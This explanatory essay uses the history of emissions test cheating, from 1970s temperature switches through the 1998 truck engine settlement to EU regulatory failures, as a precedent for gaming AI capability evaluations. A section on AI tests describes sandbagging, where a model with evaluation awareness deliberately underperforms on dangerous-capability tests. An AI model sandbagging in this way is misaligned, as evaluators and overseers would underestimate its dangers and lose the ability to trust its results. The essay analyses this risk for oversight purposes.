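# Emissions test cheating as a precedent for gaming AI capability tests

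## Fixed tests, driving cycles and capability thresholds

Emissions test cheating means building a vehicle to pollute less in the official test than it does on the road. Governments limit the pollutants in new cars' exhaust and check each model in a laboratory, using a published procedure. Several car and truck makers, most famously Volkswagen, have sold vehicles with software that ran the emission controls properly during the test and less well outside it. Many more have legally tuned their products to the test, and makers of televisions and household appliances have done the same with similar energy tests.

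AI developers now also run tests whose results can be costly for them. Before releasing a new model, they try to find out whether it could give serious help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and several have promised stronger safeguards if it could. Like carmakers, they prefer one result to the other and know a good deal about the test in advance. How similar the two cases are depends on the details, and car testing has decades more history to draw them from.

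### Why regulators fix and publish the test

A test that decides whether a company may sell a product should give the same result whoever runs it. Two drivers who take the same car through traffic on different days will measure different emissions because of a headwind, a hill or harder acceleration. Regulators therefore fix the temperature, the state of the car and its speed at every moment, and they publish all of these conditions. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that an independent party can carry out a standardized, public test openly and fairly. A manufacturer whose car fails can repeat the test, and a rival can check that no one else had an easier one.

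The drawback of a fixed test is that the maker knows which minutes of driving count, and cutting pollution at any other time brings it no benefit with the regulator. If cutting pollution uses fuel, reduces power or costs money, competition pushes the maker to do it only during the test. Contag and colleagues report that deliberately altering a car's behaviour during the test is colloquially called "cycle beating". A secret test would make this harder, but a maker could not prepare for it or easily contest the result.

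### A laboratory test, step by step

The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds it in place while its drive wheels turn on rollers. The rollers apply varying resistance to imitate the load the engine would meet on a road. A driver follows a driving cycle, a fixed profile of speed over time, while instruments measure the tailpipe emissions.

The main US test cycle for cars is the FTP-75 (Federal Test Procedure). The driver starts the engine cold, in air of 20 to 30 °C, and follows the first 505 seconds of a city driving schedule. A "stabilized" phase follows without a break and ends at second 1,372. The driver then switches the engine off for about ten minutes, restarts it warm and repeats the first 505 seconds. According to DieselNet's *FTP-75*, the laboratory collects the exhaust from each phase in a separate Teflon bag and weights the results by 0.43 for the cold start,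 1.0 for the stabilized phase and 0.57 for the warm start. In effect, the test averages two trips that share the same stabilized phase, with a weight of 43% for the trip started cold and 57% for the trip started warm.

Without the pause, the cycle lasts 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes. It covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph and never goes above 56.7 mph. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the whole speed profile as a downloadable text file of about 17 kilobytes.

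The FTP-75 test covers neither driving at 70 mph nor driving in freezing temperatures. American regulators addressed part of this gap by adding tests. According to DieselNet, cars from model year 2000 also had to pass one cycle with fast, aggressive driving and another with the air conditioning on.

Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) to test the diesel cars at the centre of the later scandals. The NEDC consists of smooth changes in speed, constant speeds and stops, unlike the FTP-75, which has the jagged profile of real city traffic. It repeats a slow urban pattern several times, then ends with one faster stretch. This regularity makes the cycle easy to reproduce, but also easy to distinguish from ordinary driving. The result counted towards type approval, the European procedure in which an authority approves a vehicle model for sale after testing sample vehicles, so results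 from a few cars on rollers applied to all the cars of that model built later.

A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) is a set of instruments carried on a car to measure its exhaust on ordinary roads. Its results are somewhat less repeatable than those of a laboratory test, because traffic, weather and gradient change from trip to trip, but it covers driving that a laboratory cycle leaves out.

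### Why a clean diesel costs something to run

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form when the heat of combustion makes the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine. A petrol engine mixes fuel and air before a spark ignites them. A diesel engine compresses the air first and then injects fuel, which ignites in the hot air before the two have mixed evenly. Fuel-rich pockets leave soot, while hot regions with excess oxygen produce NOx. The excess oxygen also stops the type of catalyst ordinarily used in petrol cars from breaking down the NOx, so diesel makers need other methods, each with drawbacks.

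Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine intake. This cuts NOx considerably but increases soot, which collects in a particulate filter. According to Contag and colleagues, the filter must burn itself clean roughly every 500 km, and each burn takes 10 to 15 minutes at exhaust temperatures that a car on short town trips may never reach. More recirculation therefore means more filter trouble for the owner.

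A NOx trap stores the gases in a catalyst instead. It fills up in 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine then has to run on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to empty it, which burns extra fuel and makes extra soot.

Urea injection (selective catalytic reduction) works better than the trap. It sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it helps convert the NOx. The maker has to fit a more complicated system, with a tank that the owner has to keep filled. If a car injects less urea, customers notice that it needs fewer refills but have no way of noticing that it emits more NOx.

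The amount of this equipment a car needed depended on the market. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) compares the NOx limits for Volkswagen's diesels, which were 43.5 milligrams per kilometre in the United States and 180 in Europe under the Euro 5 standard. Recirculation alone was typically enough to meet the European limit, but meeting the American one also required a trap or urea injection.

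One computer, the engine control unit, manages all of these systems. It reads dozens of signals, including vehicle speed, air pressure, temperatures and pedal positions, and it sets the fuel injection, the recirculation valve and the dose of urea. In the units that Contag and colleagues examined, a supplier wrote the software and each carmaker adapted it to a model by setting calibration values. A carmaker can therefore change the emission strategy by editing a few numbers in a file. Official testers measure only what leaves the tailpipe, so they have almost no chance of spotting such a change.

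### What the law calls a defeat device

American rules define a defeat device as a type of auxiliary emission control device. eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, the current online text of the federal rules, defines the broader term as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or some other quantity in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off any part of the emission controls. Software and its calibration count as elements of design. Such a device is a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions reasonably expected in "normal vehicle operation and use".

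There are four exceptions. A device escapes the label if:

- the official driving cycles already substantially include the conditions in which it acts;
- the vehicle needs it as protection against damage or accident;
- it does no more than starting the engine requires; or
- it keeps an emergency vehicle, such as an ambulance, from losing power.

The exception for conditions within the test makes sense because weakening an emission control under those conditions will worsen the measured result. EPA (2011), the text in force while Volkswagen was selling its diesels, had the same core but no exception for emergency vehicles.

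The European Union's Regulation 715/2007 puts the sensing and the weakening into a single definition with nearly the same wording. It bans defeat devices, with exceptions for engine starting, for conditions that the test procedures substantially include, and for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident "and for safe operation of the vehicle". Muncrief and colleagues, writing for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, judged the differences between the two texts "minute and immaterial". Courts later spent years interpreting the European exceptions.

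Enforcement differed between the United States and Europe. In the United States, a manufacturer applying for certification had to list every auxiliary device, describe what it sensed and controlled, and justify any that weakened the emission controls. EPA could refuse the certificate, and it could fine a violator up to $37,500 per vehicle. Muncrief and colleagues found no close counterpart in the European implementing rules, which did not specify how a manufacturer should disclose a device, who should review it or by what criteria. Penalties were up to each member state. A European manufacturer could therefore decide for itself that an exception applied, and the approving authority might never hear of the device.

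The European Union has since written a definition that no longer includes sensing. Its Euro 7 regulation, adopted in April 2024, applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and bans any "manipulation device". The term covers any design element that makes a vehicle appear compliant when tested although it breaks the rules when driven outside a test, and any that manipulates data on, for example, fuel consumption or battery durability. The older regulation remains in force until July 2030.

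### Recognition, tuning and plain shortfall

A car may emit more on the road than in the laboratory for quite different reasons, and the measured gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

One way to cheat is to recognize the test. The software checks for signs that the car is on rollers, such as a steering wheel that stays still while the wheels turn, or a driving time and distance that match the published cycle. If it finds them, it switches to a cleaner mode. The engine's needs don't explain the switch.

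Tuning to the test's conditions requires no such detection. A maker knows that the laboratory is at 20 to 30 °C and sets the emission controls to work fully in that range, called a thermal window, and to taper off in colder air. Because the software responds to the actual temperature, the controls would also work fully on a mild day on the road, so the maker can offer a technical reason for the design, whether or not that reason is sound. Other tuning requires no sensor, such as choosing gear ratios that suit the driving cycle.

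In a plain shortfall, the emissions equipment works at full capacity but still doesn't clean the exhaust enough. A small catalyst, for example, may be adequate at city speeds but not on a motorway. The maker may have known this and saved money by it, but nothing in the car turns the emissions controls off or down.

These categories do not match the law neatly. Neither the American definition nor the older European one mentions recognizing a test, and Volkswagen's representatives told a British parliamentary committee that European rules did not forbid it. Both definitions cover sensing that weakens the controls in normal use. They therefore cover test recognition if the controls then weaken on the road, and on their face they also cover a thermal window, unless an exception applies. They do not cover a plain shortfall, because it involves no sensing. The Euro 7 wording depends on the outcome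 and, read literally, might cover some shortfalls as well.

An investigator has to read the software or vary the test to tell the categories apart. Engine protection can't explain a jump in emissions when the car repeats the same cycle with the steering wheel turned.

### Tests of what an AI model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and the evaluations relevant here test for dangerous abilities. Testers might ask a model questions about laboratory work with viruses, or have it try to break into an isolated, deliberately vulnerable computer network. They then count how many tasks it completes. Some evaluations instead compare how people perform with and without the model's help.

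Developers use the results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. This promise is called an if-then commitment. A typical one is that if a model can substantially help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer will guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) more closely and block such requests before release. Unlike an emission limit, which is a number such as 43.5 milligrams per kilometre, a capability threshold is usually described in words, so somebody has to judge which test score amounts to crossing it.

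The score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. They can write better instructions, supply tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, allow repeated attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the help it was given. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 64% for twenty attempts. Two testers can therefore honestly report very different results for the same model if one allows a single attempt and the other allows twenty.

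On most AI tests a developer wants a high score because it attracts customers and investors. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer can have a commercial reason to want a low one. Crossing a threshold may delay a release, require more spending on security, and bring in filters that also block legitimate biologists and security engineers. Some of these burdens last as long as the product is in use, as refilling urea does in a diesel car. But a developer that misses a real danger risks a disaster and the liability for it, and some developers may like to advertise how powerful their models are. A developer that still prefers a low score can act on that preference simply by not trying very hard.

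Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging. The developer may arrange it, for example by training a model to fail certain questions, or the model may do it without being asked. A model that sandbags unasked usually needs evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability is the counterpart of a car's test-recognition software, except that a model could acquire it in training without an engineer writing the rule.

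## American defeat device cases from the 1970s to the 1998 truck engine settlement

EPA published its first guidance on defeat devices on 11 December 1972, according to *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). The agency was two years old, and engines did not yet depend on software. Over the next 26 years the government pursued car and truck makers over switches, computer chips and engine software. The main cases ended in orders or settlements, so no trial tested the makers' defences.

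### Temperature switches

In January 1973 EPA ordered Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota to stop using switches that turned off pollution controls in cold weather. The switches left the controls on during the official test, which took place in a warm laboratory. The order applied to about 2 million 1973-model cars that the companies had yet to build, and did not require a recall of cars already on the road. The companies complied but denied that the switches were defeat devices, saying that they made engines more efficient and reduced pollution.

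Volkswagen had sold about 25,000 vehicles from the 1973 model year with similar switches. It listed the switches when it applied to sell its 1974 models, and EPA rejected them. According to the Daily Herald's *Carmakers cheating on emissions almost as old as pollution tests*, the company then admitted that it had already sold 1973 models with the switches. The government sued. Gardella and Brunker, drawing on a 1974 Wall Street Journal report, write that the complaint accused Volkswagen of not reporting the switches to regulators. Volkswagen settled in March 1974 for $120,000, less than $5 a vehicle, and admitted no wrongdoing.

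These switches did in hardware what a thermal window later did with a calibration value.

### Cadillacs, Ford vans and Honda's warning light

In 1991 General Motors designed a new engine computer chip for Cadillacs after customers complained of stalling. The chip added fuel whenever the climate control was on, for heating or cooling, but the official emissions test ran with the climate control off. When there is too much fuel for the available air, some of the carbon burns only partly and leaves the engine as carbon monoxide.

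EPA noticed the problem during testing in autumn 1993. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995), the cars emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile with the climate control on, against a limit of 3.4. GM agreed to pay an $11 million fine, spend more than $25 million recalling and repairing 470,000 cars, and spend up to $8.75 million on projects to offset the pollution. When the recall began in 1996, the Justice Department's *General Motors to Begin Cadillac Recall* (1996) put the number of cars at up to 587,000.

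In a statement published by WardsAuto, GM argued that the cars had passed the official test and had valid certificates, and that the excess emissions were "off-cycle", meaning that they arose in conditions the test did not include. It also said that adding fuel when the air conditioning ran was common engineering practice, and that the government objected mainly because the chip added fuel even when the air-conditioning compressor was not running. The legal definition of a defeat device doesn't depend on motive, so the chip could still count as one even though it addressed a real fault and GM may never have meant to cheat on the test. Passing the official test doesn't rule out a defeat device either, since a car with one would be expected to pass. The government also accused GM of failing to tell EPA about the chip.

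In June 1998 the government announced settlements with Ford and Honda on the same day. Ford had fitted 60,000 Econoline vans of the 1997 model year with an electronic control strategy that saved fuel. EPA's *Clean Air Act Prohibits “Defeat Devices” in Vehicles, Engines* (1998) describes NOx emissions well beyond the legal limits when the vans travelled at highway speed. Ford stopped selling the vans and began switching off the strategy in March 1997, after EPA contacted it. The settlement cost it $7.8 million:

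- $2.5 million in civil penalties;
- up to $2.5 million for credits covering 2,500 tons of NOx;
- $1.5 million for pollution projects; and
- about $1.3 million to deactivate the strategy in the vans.

The government alleged that Honda had disabled the engine misfire monitor on 1.6 million cars and had not said so when it applied for certificates. A misfire sends unburnt fuel into the exhaust, where it can damage the catalyst, and the monitor is supposed to turn on a dashboard light when this happens. With the monitor disabled, neither owners nor state inspectors who relied on the car's stored data would know that the engine needed repair. The Justice Department's *American Honda Agrees to $267 Million Settlement* (1998) lists $12.6 million in civil penalties and $4.5 million for environmental projects. Honda spent most of the rest, at least $250 million, on longer warranties, engine checks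 and free tune-ups.

### Fuel-saving timing in truck engines

The settlement the government announced on 22 October 1998 was much larger. It covered Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo, which together made 95% of the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the United States.

Regulators tested truck engines on a dynamometer, outside the truck. The test cycle, also called the Federal Test Procedure, took 20 minutes and had four parts: light New York traffic, heavier Los Angeles traffic, a crowded Los Angeles expressway, and the New York part again. Engineers call this a transient test because the engine's speed and load keep changing. On average, the engine delivered only 20 to 25% of the maximum power available at a given speed. The test therefore hardly covered a loaded truck cruising on a highway for hours.

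A truck burns much of its fuel while cruising, and the engine computer can save some of it by injecting the fuel earlier. The fuel then burns at a higher pressure and temperature, so the engine gets more work out of it, but the extra heat produces more NOx. Later injection reduces NOx but uses more fuel. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Consent Decree Under the Clean Air Act* (1998), the government alleged in its complaints that the makers' software used one injection timing to control NOx on the test and a different one in actual use. DieselNet describes a switch to fuel-efficient, high-NOx modes during highway driving.

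Margo Oge, who directed EPA's Office of Mobile Sources, explained in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that the computer sensed timing, speed and temperature. She said emissions stayed low as long as conditions resembled the test, and otherwise NOx doubled or tripled. The software therefore did not have to identify a laboratory, and a truck in city traffic would also have run clean.

The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) estimates that the makers sold 1.3 million of these engines. The engines emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway. In 1998 alone, the excess was more than 1.3 million tons, or 6% of all NOx from American cars, trucks and industry. Sales had begun as early as 1988, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998), so the practice may have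 gone on for about nine years before EPA acted.

EPA said it discovered the practice in 1997, after one company's engine failed an emissions test and the agency examined the engine more rigorously than usual. Around the same time, the agency began using "rovers", devices that measured a truck's emissions on the road. It then asked other companies about their engines and found that the practice was common.

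### Why the makers called it lawful

The engine makers denied breaking the law. Their engines passed the test EPA had written, and they said the agency had known for years how the electronic controls worked. They told Transport Topics they settled because litigation would have taken too long and cost too much. They also needed a new certificate each year to keep selling engines, and EPA had given them only conditional ones for 1998. A Mack vice president said the agency had "held a gun to our head" by threatening to withhold certification for 1999.

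How much EPA knew is still disputed. Oge said the agency knew nothing of the practice before 1997 and that none of the companies had told it about these devices. According to Transport Topics' *Good News, Not So Good News*, the makers insisted they had warned EPA as early as 1994 that the test did not represent real driving and that they could pass it by adjusting their electronic controls. If they did, EPA missed a clear warning. But the makers would also have known exactly how the test could mislead, and complaining about a test in general is not the same as describing the software in a particular engine.

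In 2000 the House Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, called EPA "grossly negligent" for leaving a flawed test in place. Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000) reports the committee's estimate that this failure may have contributed to up to 5,600 early deaths and cost as much as $31 billion in health damage. These figures deserve caution because it was an election year and the chairman reportedly wanted to embarrass the Clinton administration. The committee did not decide whether the software was illegal and thought neither side would have clearly won at trial.

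The government seems to have had the better case on the wording of the rule. The software sensed how the engine was running and weakened NOx control in ordinary highway driving. The engine makers would have had difficulty claiming the exception for conditions that the test substantially includes, because they complained that the test did not represent real use.

### The duty to disclose

Volkswagen in 1973, GM, Honda and the truck engine makers were all accused of failing to tell EPA something it needed to know for certification. Manufacturers must list every auxiliary emission control device in the application, which gives the government a second way to bring a case. Engineers can argue for years about whether an engine needs a certain injection timing to run well, but it is much easier to check whether the application mentioned that timing.

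Disclosure of auxiliary devices lets EPA object before the vehicles reach customers, as it did with Volkswagen's 1974 models. In 1978, as emission controls grew more complicated, the agency expanded its guidance to help itself and manufacturers judge questionable devices. In 1998 it sent makers of heavy-duty diesel engines a letter on how to report such devices and how it would evaluate them.

The weakness of relying on a company's paperwork is that the company can leave out what it wants to hide. EPA could show that the paperwork was incomplete only after it had found the Cadillac chip and the truck software by measuring emissions.

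### What the truck settlement changed

Each company signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. Together they paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, then the largest sum for breaking an environmental law. That was about $64 an engine, compared with about $42 for each Ford van, $23 for each Cadillac and $8 for each Honda. The companies also agreed to spend $109.5 million on projects to reduce NOx, and EPA expected them to spend over $850 million on cleaner engines, repairs and new testing.

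The decrees did less about engines already in use. Only some pickup trucks were recalled. The makers had to supply kits that reduced NOx, but mechanics would install them only when rebuilding an engine, so a truck could keep its old software until then.

The makers had to cut emissions from new engines substantially by the end of 1998. They also had to meet the planned January 2004 standard by October 2002, 15 months early. These requirements brought cleaner engines to market sooner, but without further checks they would not have closed the gap between emissions in tests and on the road.

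One of these was the EURO III test, a European steady-state test that measures an engine at a series of constant speeds and loads. It covered the steady running that the transient test had missed. EPA later added a version of it to certification for all makers. But it was still a published laboratory procedure, so makers could prepare for it too.

The decrees also set "not-to-exceed" limits, which apply in real driving rather than over a prescribed test cycle. They cover a zone of engine speeds and torque (turning force). In the version EPA later adopted, the zone excludes the lowest speeds and any point below 30% of the engine's maximum torque or 30% of its maximum power. If the engine stays in the zone for at least 30 seconds, its average emissions over that time must not exceed the limit, which is generally 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory limit. A maker can no longer save fuel on the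 highway by letting NOx triple, because the limits apply whenever a truck is in the zone, on any road.

The zone also excludes idling, light loads and bursts shorter than 30 seconds, so a truck that mostly drives slowly through a city may produce little data that a regulator can use.

Checking these limits required instruments that could be carried on a truck, and the decrees made the companies pay to develop them. The companies hired West Virginia University, which built the Mobile Emissions Measurement System. *Measurement of In-Use, On-Board Emissions from Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2001) confirms that the system was developed under the decrees and could report NOx and carbon dioxide over 30-second windows. West Virginia University (2002) describes how its researchers developed the system, worked out procedures and routes, and then tested various diesel engines in service.

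Some later accounts give the university more credit than that. Claims Journal (2015) reports that the university's researchers discovered the truck makers' devices in October 1998, but the Justice Department dates the discovery to an EPA test the year before. WVUToday's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) calls the university's system the world's first mobile on-board system for measuring diesel emissions, but the 2001 paper reviews earlier on-board systems. The university turned on-road measurement into a workable procedure for enforcing limits, and its researchers later used that experience to test Volkswagen's diesel cars.

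In 2005, EPA adopted a general rule requiring on-road testing of heavy-duty engines from 2007. Each year EPA may select up to a quarter of a manufacturer's larger engine families, and the manufacturer must then test in-use trucks with those engines.

The Justice Department predicted in 1998 that the settlement would prevent 75 million tons of NOx over 27 years. Later evidence doesn't separate the settlement's effect from that of the stricter standards that followed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Demonstrates Effective Controls for Its On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance Program* (2019) concluded that EPA's controls were effective at detecting and preventing violations by makers of heavy-duty vehicles, but could be improved. Cooke (2026), in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, credits the rules that followed the scandal with large cuts in soot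 and NOx from new trucks. He writes for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and warns that current proposals from EPA and Congress would weaken the rules and their enforcement.

### Why cars kept their laboratory tests

On-road testing made it practical to retest truck engines already in use. Retesting one in the laboratory meant removing it from the truck, which ICCT describes as prohibitively expensive. A car can be driven onto the laboratory's rollers, so EPA had been retesting customers' cars since the 1970s, and from model year 2001 it required manufacturers to do the same.

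That programme was good at finding parts that wore out or broke. EPA had created it after discovering that the old durability tests, in which a car drove around a track almost without stopping, badly underestimated emissions from ageing cars. But the retests still used laboratory cycles, so a car that detected those cycles could pass at any age.

EPA also had some reason to think its checks on cars were working. According to ICCT, it recalled about a third of the cars and light trucks built in a typical year during the first 10 to 15 years of the recall programme, but only 5% to 10% in the 1990s. Better catalysts and durability testing explain much of the improvement. But a falling recall rate could not show whether cars had undetected defeat devices.

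EPA added laboratory cycles for cars that covered fast driving and air conditioning, including the conditions behind the Cadillac case. It was already drafting the air-conditioning rules when it settled with GM. But the new cycles were fixed and public like the old one, and the consent decrees bound only the engine makers that signed them. EPA did not issue detailed guidance on screening cars for defeat devices until September 2015, after it had accused Volkswagen.

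## European warnings about on-road diesel emissions before 2015

European officials knew for about ten years before the Volkswagen scandal that diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The European Union had also banned defeat devices in cars after the American cases of the 1990s. Yet no European authority searched a car for one before September 2015.

Much of the evidence comes from a committee of inquiry that the European Parliament set up in December 2015. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) sets out what the committee learned from hearings, questionnaires and internal letters. The committee had no power to summon witnesses, and it accused the European Commission, the EU's executive, of deliberately delaying documents. Its members were politicians judging other politicians, so the letters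 and dates they published are more reliable than their conclusions.

### Road measurements from 2007 to 2014

In August 2005 the European Commission's environment department asked the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's own scientific body, to explore using portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS) on cars, because the existing instruments were made for trucks. Road tests began in 2007, and that December *Mobile Measurement of Pollutant Emissions and Fuel Consumption of Road Vehicles* (Rubino, Bonnel and colleagues, 2007) reported on the early work.

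The best-known results are in the Joint Research Centre's *Analyzing on-road emissions of light-duty vehicles with Portable Emission Measurement Systems* (2011). The researchers drove six diesels, five petrol cars and a hybrid over the same four routes. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, the diesels' NOx emissions averaged 2 to 4 times the legal limit and reached 14 times the limit in some test windows, which are shorter parts of a drive. For a second study, *A complementary emissions test for light-duty vehicles* (2013), the researchers added three newer diesels built to the Euro 5 standard.

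The 2011 and 2013 studies by the Joint Research Centre (JRC) identified the vehicles only by letters. The JRC named them in 2015, in *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*. Of the nine diesels, three were Fiats, three Volkswagens, two Renaults and one a BMW. The JRC stressed that it had wanted to find out whether road testing was feasible, not whether these models complied with the law. Most of the cars were rented, some had covered 100,000 km, and no one had checked their maintenance. Traffic and weather also varied between tests.

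The results are therefore weak evidence about any one car model. But the researchers tested the petrol cars in much the same way and found their emissions generally well controlled, so poor maintenance and bad weather are unlikely to explain why the diesels did so much worse.

Roadside measurements in Britain from about 2011 also indicated that diesel NOx had not fallen as successive European standards implied. The sensors read the exhaust of whatever cars passed, so their data usefully supplemented the JRC's tests of only a few cars.

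Gieseke and Gerbrandy conclude that real emissions had stayed essentially constant for 15 years, even as the limits became stricter. The NOx limit for diesel cars fell from 180 milligrams per kilometre under Euro 5 to 80 under Euro 6, which applied to new models from 2014. A car that consistently emitted 360 milligrams per kilometre on the road would have emitted twice the Euro 5 limit and 4.5 times the Euro 6 limit.

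By 2013 researchers were also measuring Euro 6 cars. *Investigations and real world emission performance of Euro 6 light-duty vehicles* (Ligterink, Kadijk and colleagues, 2013) reported on them for the Dutch infrastructure ministry. ICCT (2014), published in October, reported road results from 1.0 to 25.4 times the Euro 6 limit. The best and worst cars both used urea injection, so a diesel with this equipment could meet the limit on the road but did not always do so.

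Car buyers could not use most of this information. TNO (2016), the Dutch research organization behind the 2013 study, acknowledged that until then it had published its results without naming makes and models. ICCT also labeled cars with letters instead of names. Regulators and researchers could see that diesels in general were dirty, but a maker whose car performed badly had little reason to fear losing customers.

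### Letters between the commissioners

In the European Commission, the industry department was responsible for emission standards and the environment department for air quality. In September 2008 the environment department sent the industry department a note about using portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS) to check emissions on the road.

The Commission presented the JRC's results to governments and interest groups in November 2010. Participants concluded that a road test should be ready for adoption by the end of 2012. In January 2011 Antonio Tajani, the commissioner for industry, set up a working group to develop the test, and the group planned for it to apply from the same dates as the Euro 6 limits.

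In November 2012 the Commission proposed a slower schedule. From 2014, makers would only have to record and report road emissions, and binding limits would follow within three years. The Commission explained that meeting the Euro 6 limit in normal driving would require "a significant redesign of diesel vehicles". The law already required cars to comply "in normal use". The Commission thus publicly accepted that, for some years, makers would sell Euro 6 diesels that met the limit only in the laboratory.

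In January 2013 Denmark's environment minister, Ida Auken, wrote to Tajani and to Janez Potočnik, the environment commissioner. She called the schedule "unacceptable" and warned that Denmark and many other countries might miss their legal targets for nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides. On 12 February Potočnik also wrote to Tajani, urging him to keep further delay to a minimum. Tajani replied on 26 March that the work had started in 2011 and that the test would apply from 2017 at the latest. He and Potočnik had jointly sent Auken much the same answer two weeks earlier.

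The environment department tried again in November 2014, when its director-general complained to his counterpart in the industry department that, after several postponements, the Commission would appear to be "even remaining passive facing the evidence on car emissions". The industry department replied a month later that it was taking all necessary steps to finish without delay.

Gieseke and Gerbrandy describe these letters as concerning an inadequate test and the time it was taking to replace it. The letters show that two commissioners and several senior officials knew about the gap between laboratory and on-road emissions, but not that anyone in the correspondence suspected carmakers of breaking the law.

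### The e-mail about "hard" cycle beating

An exchange between lower-ranking staff came much closer to that suspicion. On 30 April 2012 the JRC sent an e-mail about a Euro 5 diesel it was testing. The car met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C, the temperature range of the official test. The researchers had also found a "memory effect", in which the engine's starting temperature influenced its behaviour for at least 20 minutes, about as long as the official test lasts. An official in the industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating" and copied in the environment and transport departments.

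This looked like a narrow thermal window, and so possibly a defeat device. The maker might have claimed the exception for protecting the engine, but somebody would have had to ask whether it applied. The Commission also never used its right under a 2008 regulation to request information from approval authorities about how emission controls worked at low temperatures. The industry department's director and director-general later told the committee that no one had informed them of the e-mail.

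The JRC also raised the possibility publicly, in a 2013 study. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, the study mentions "the use of defeat strategies under normal conditions of use" and warns that exceptions to the ban left makers room to tailor a car's emissions to the narrow conditions of the test. Correspondence from 2008 and 2010 had already discussed "strange" emission behaviour, and apparently no one followed that up either.

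Specialists and senior officials widely knew about the gap between test and on-road emissions. By 2012, a few people in the Commission had specific reasons to suspect that one model had an illegal device. But the committee produced no evidence that any European authority knew of Volkswagen's test-recognition software, and it found that officials and independent researchers generally did not suspect defeat devices. As the Joint Research Centre argued in its own defence, the gap alone did not prove cheating, because less careful engine calibration outside the test conditions could also explain it.

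That defence is reasonable for the early studies but much weaker for the car in the 2012 e-mail. The JRC had already varied the temperature and found that the emission controls worked best in the range prescribed for the test. Such a result should lead to questions for the maker. The committee remarked that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought" and rejected the Commission's claim that it had lacked any indication of defeat devices.

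### Why the road test took so long

The working group had planned to choose a test method by February 2012 and finish the legal text by September 2013. It chose PEMS a year late, in February 2013, and national representatives approved the first part of the rules only in May 2015. Binding road limits for new models took effect in September 2017, about three years later than the group had planned.

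Governments and carmakers told the committee that a fair and repeatable road test is hard to design. Early PEMS for cars were heavy and not very accurate, and their results were difficult to reproduce. Witnesses also argued that reaching consensus in the EU takes time, and some denied any political interference. These points explain part of the delay, but they are less convincing for the years after November 2010, when the JRC had already concluded that PEMS were accurate enough to base regulation on.

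Industry had a strong position in the working group. By the committee's count, 21 to 23 of the 43 to 47 people at each of three meetings in 2016 represented carmakers, and another 9 to 12 represented other automotive companies. Only one or two came from research institutes or campaign groups. The Commission had excluded no one, but most national governments did not take part, campaign groups lacked the resources to attend so many meetings, and the Commission lacked technical experts of its own. The committee found that industry representatives kept reopening points the group had already settled.

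National industrial interest probably mattered too. In March 2015 Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary blocked the majority needed for the first part of the rules, which delayed the vote by two months. Later that year these six and five others, including the United Kingdom, opposed the Commission's stricter proposal for the road limits. Several of these countries have large car industries, but the size of a country's car industry doesn't fully predict its position, since Germany, the home of Volkswagen, was in neither group and Bulgaria was in the second. Potočnik's broader explanation was that after the 2008 financial crisis the EU and its members concentrated on sparing industry new burdens.

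### Why no one searched for defeat devices

Authorities failed to enforce the existing ban on defeat devices, and the delay in developing a road test does not explain why. Under the rules they had, they could have checked for the devices by running the laboratory test at 10 °C or with a warm engine.

The division of responsibility made this failure easier. The Commission wrote the rules and considered searching for illegal devices solely the job of national governments. Only the authority that had approved a model could effectively withdraw its certificate, so a country that found a suspicious car approved elsewhere could do little about it. In the United States, one agency sets the standards, certifies cars and oversees air quality. The committee accepted that the Commission had no legal duty to search for devices itself, but held that it should have asked governments to investigate. The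 governments had much less of an excuse, since they had a duty to enforce the ban and did not do so even for cars they had approved themselves.

National approval authorities had commercial reasons not to scrutinize carmakers too closely. A carmaker could apply to any of 28 national authorities, and approval from any one was valid throughout the EU. The carmaker also usually chose and paid the technical service, the organization that ran or supervised the tests, often in the carmaker's own laboratory. Some technical services also sold advice on passing the tests. Gieseke and Gerbrandy report that extra tests would have cost a service money and might have put its relationship with the carmaker at risk. Refusals were rare because a carmaker that expected one would stop the application first.

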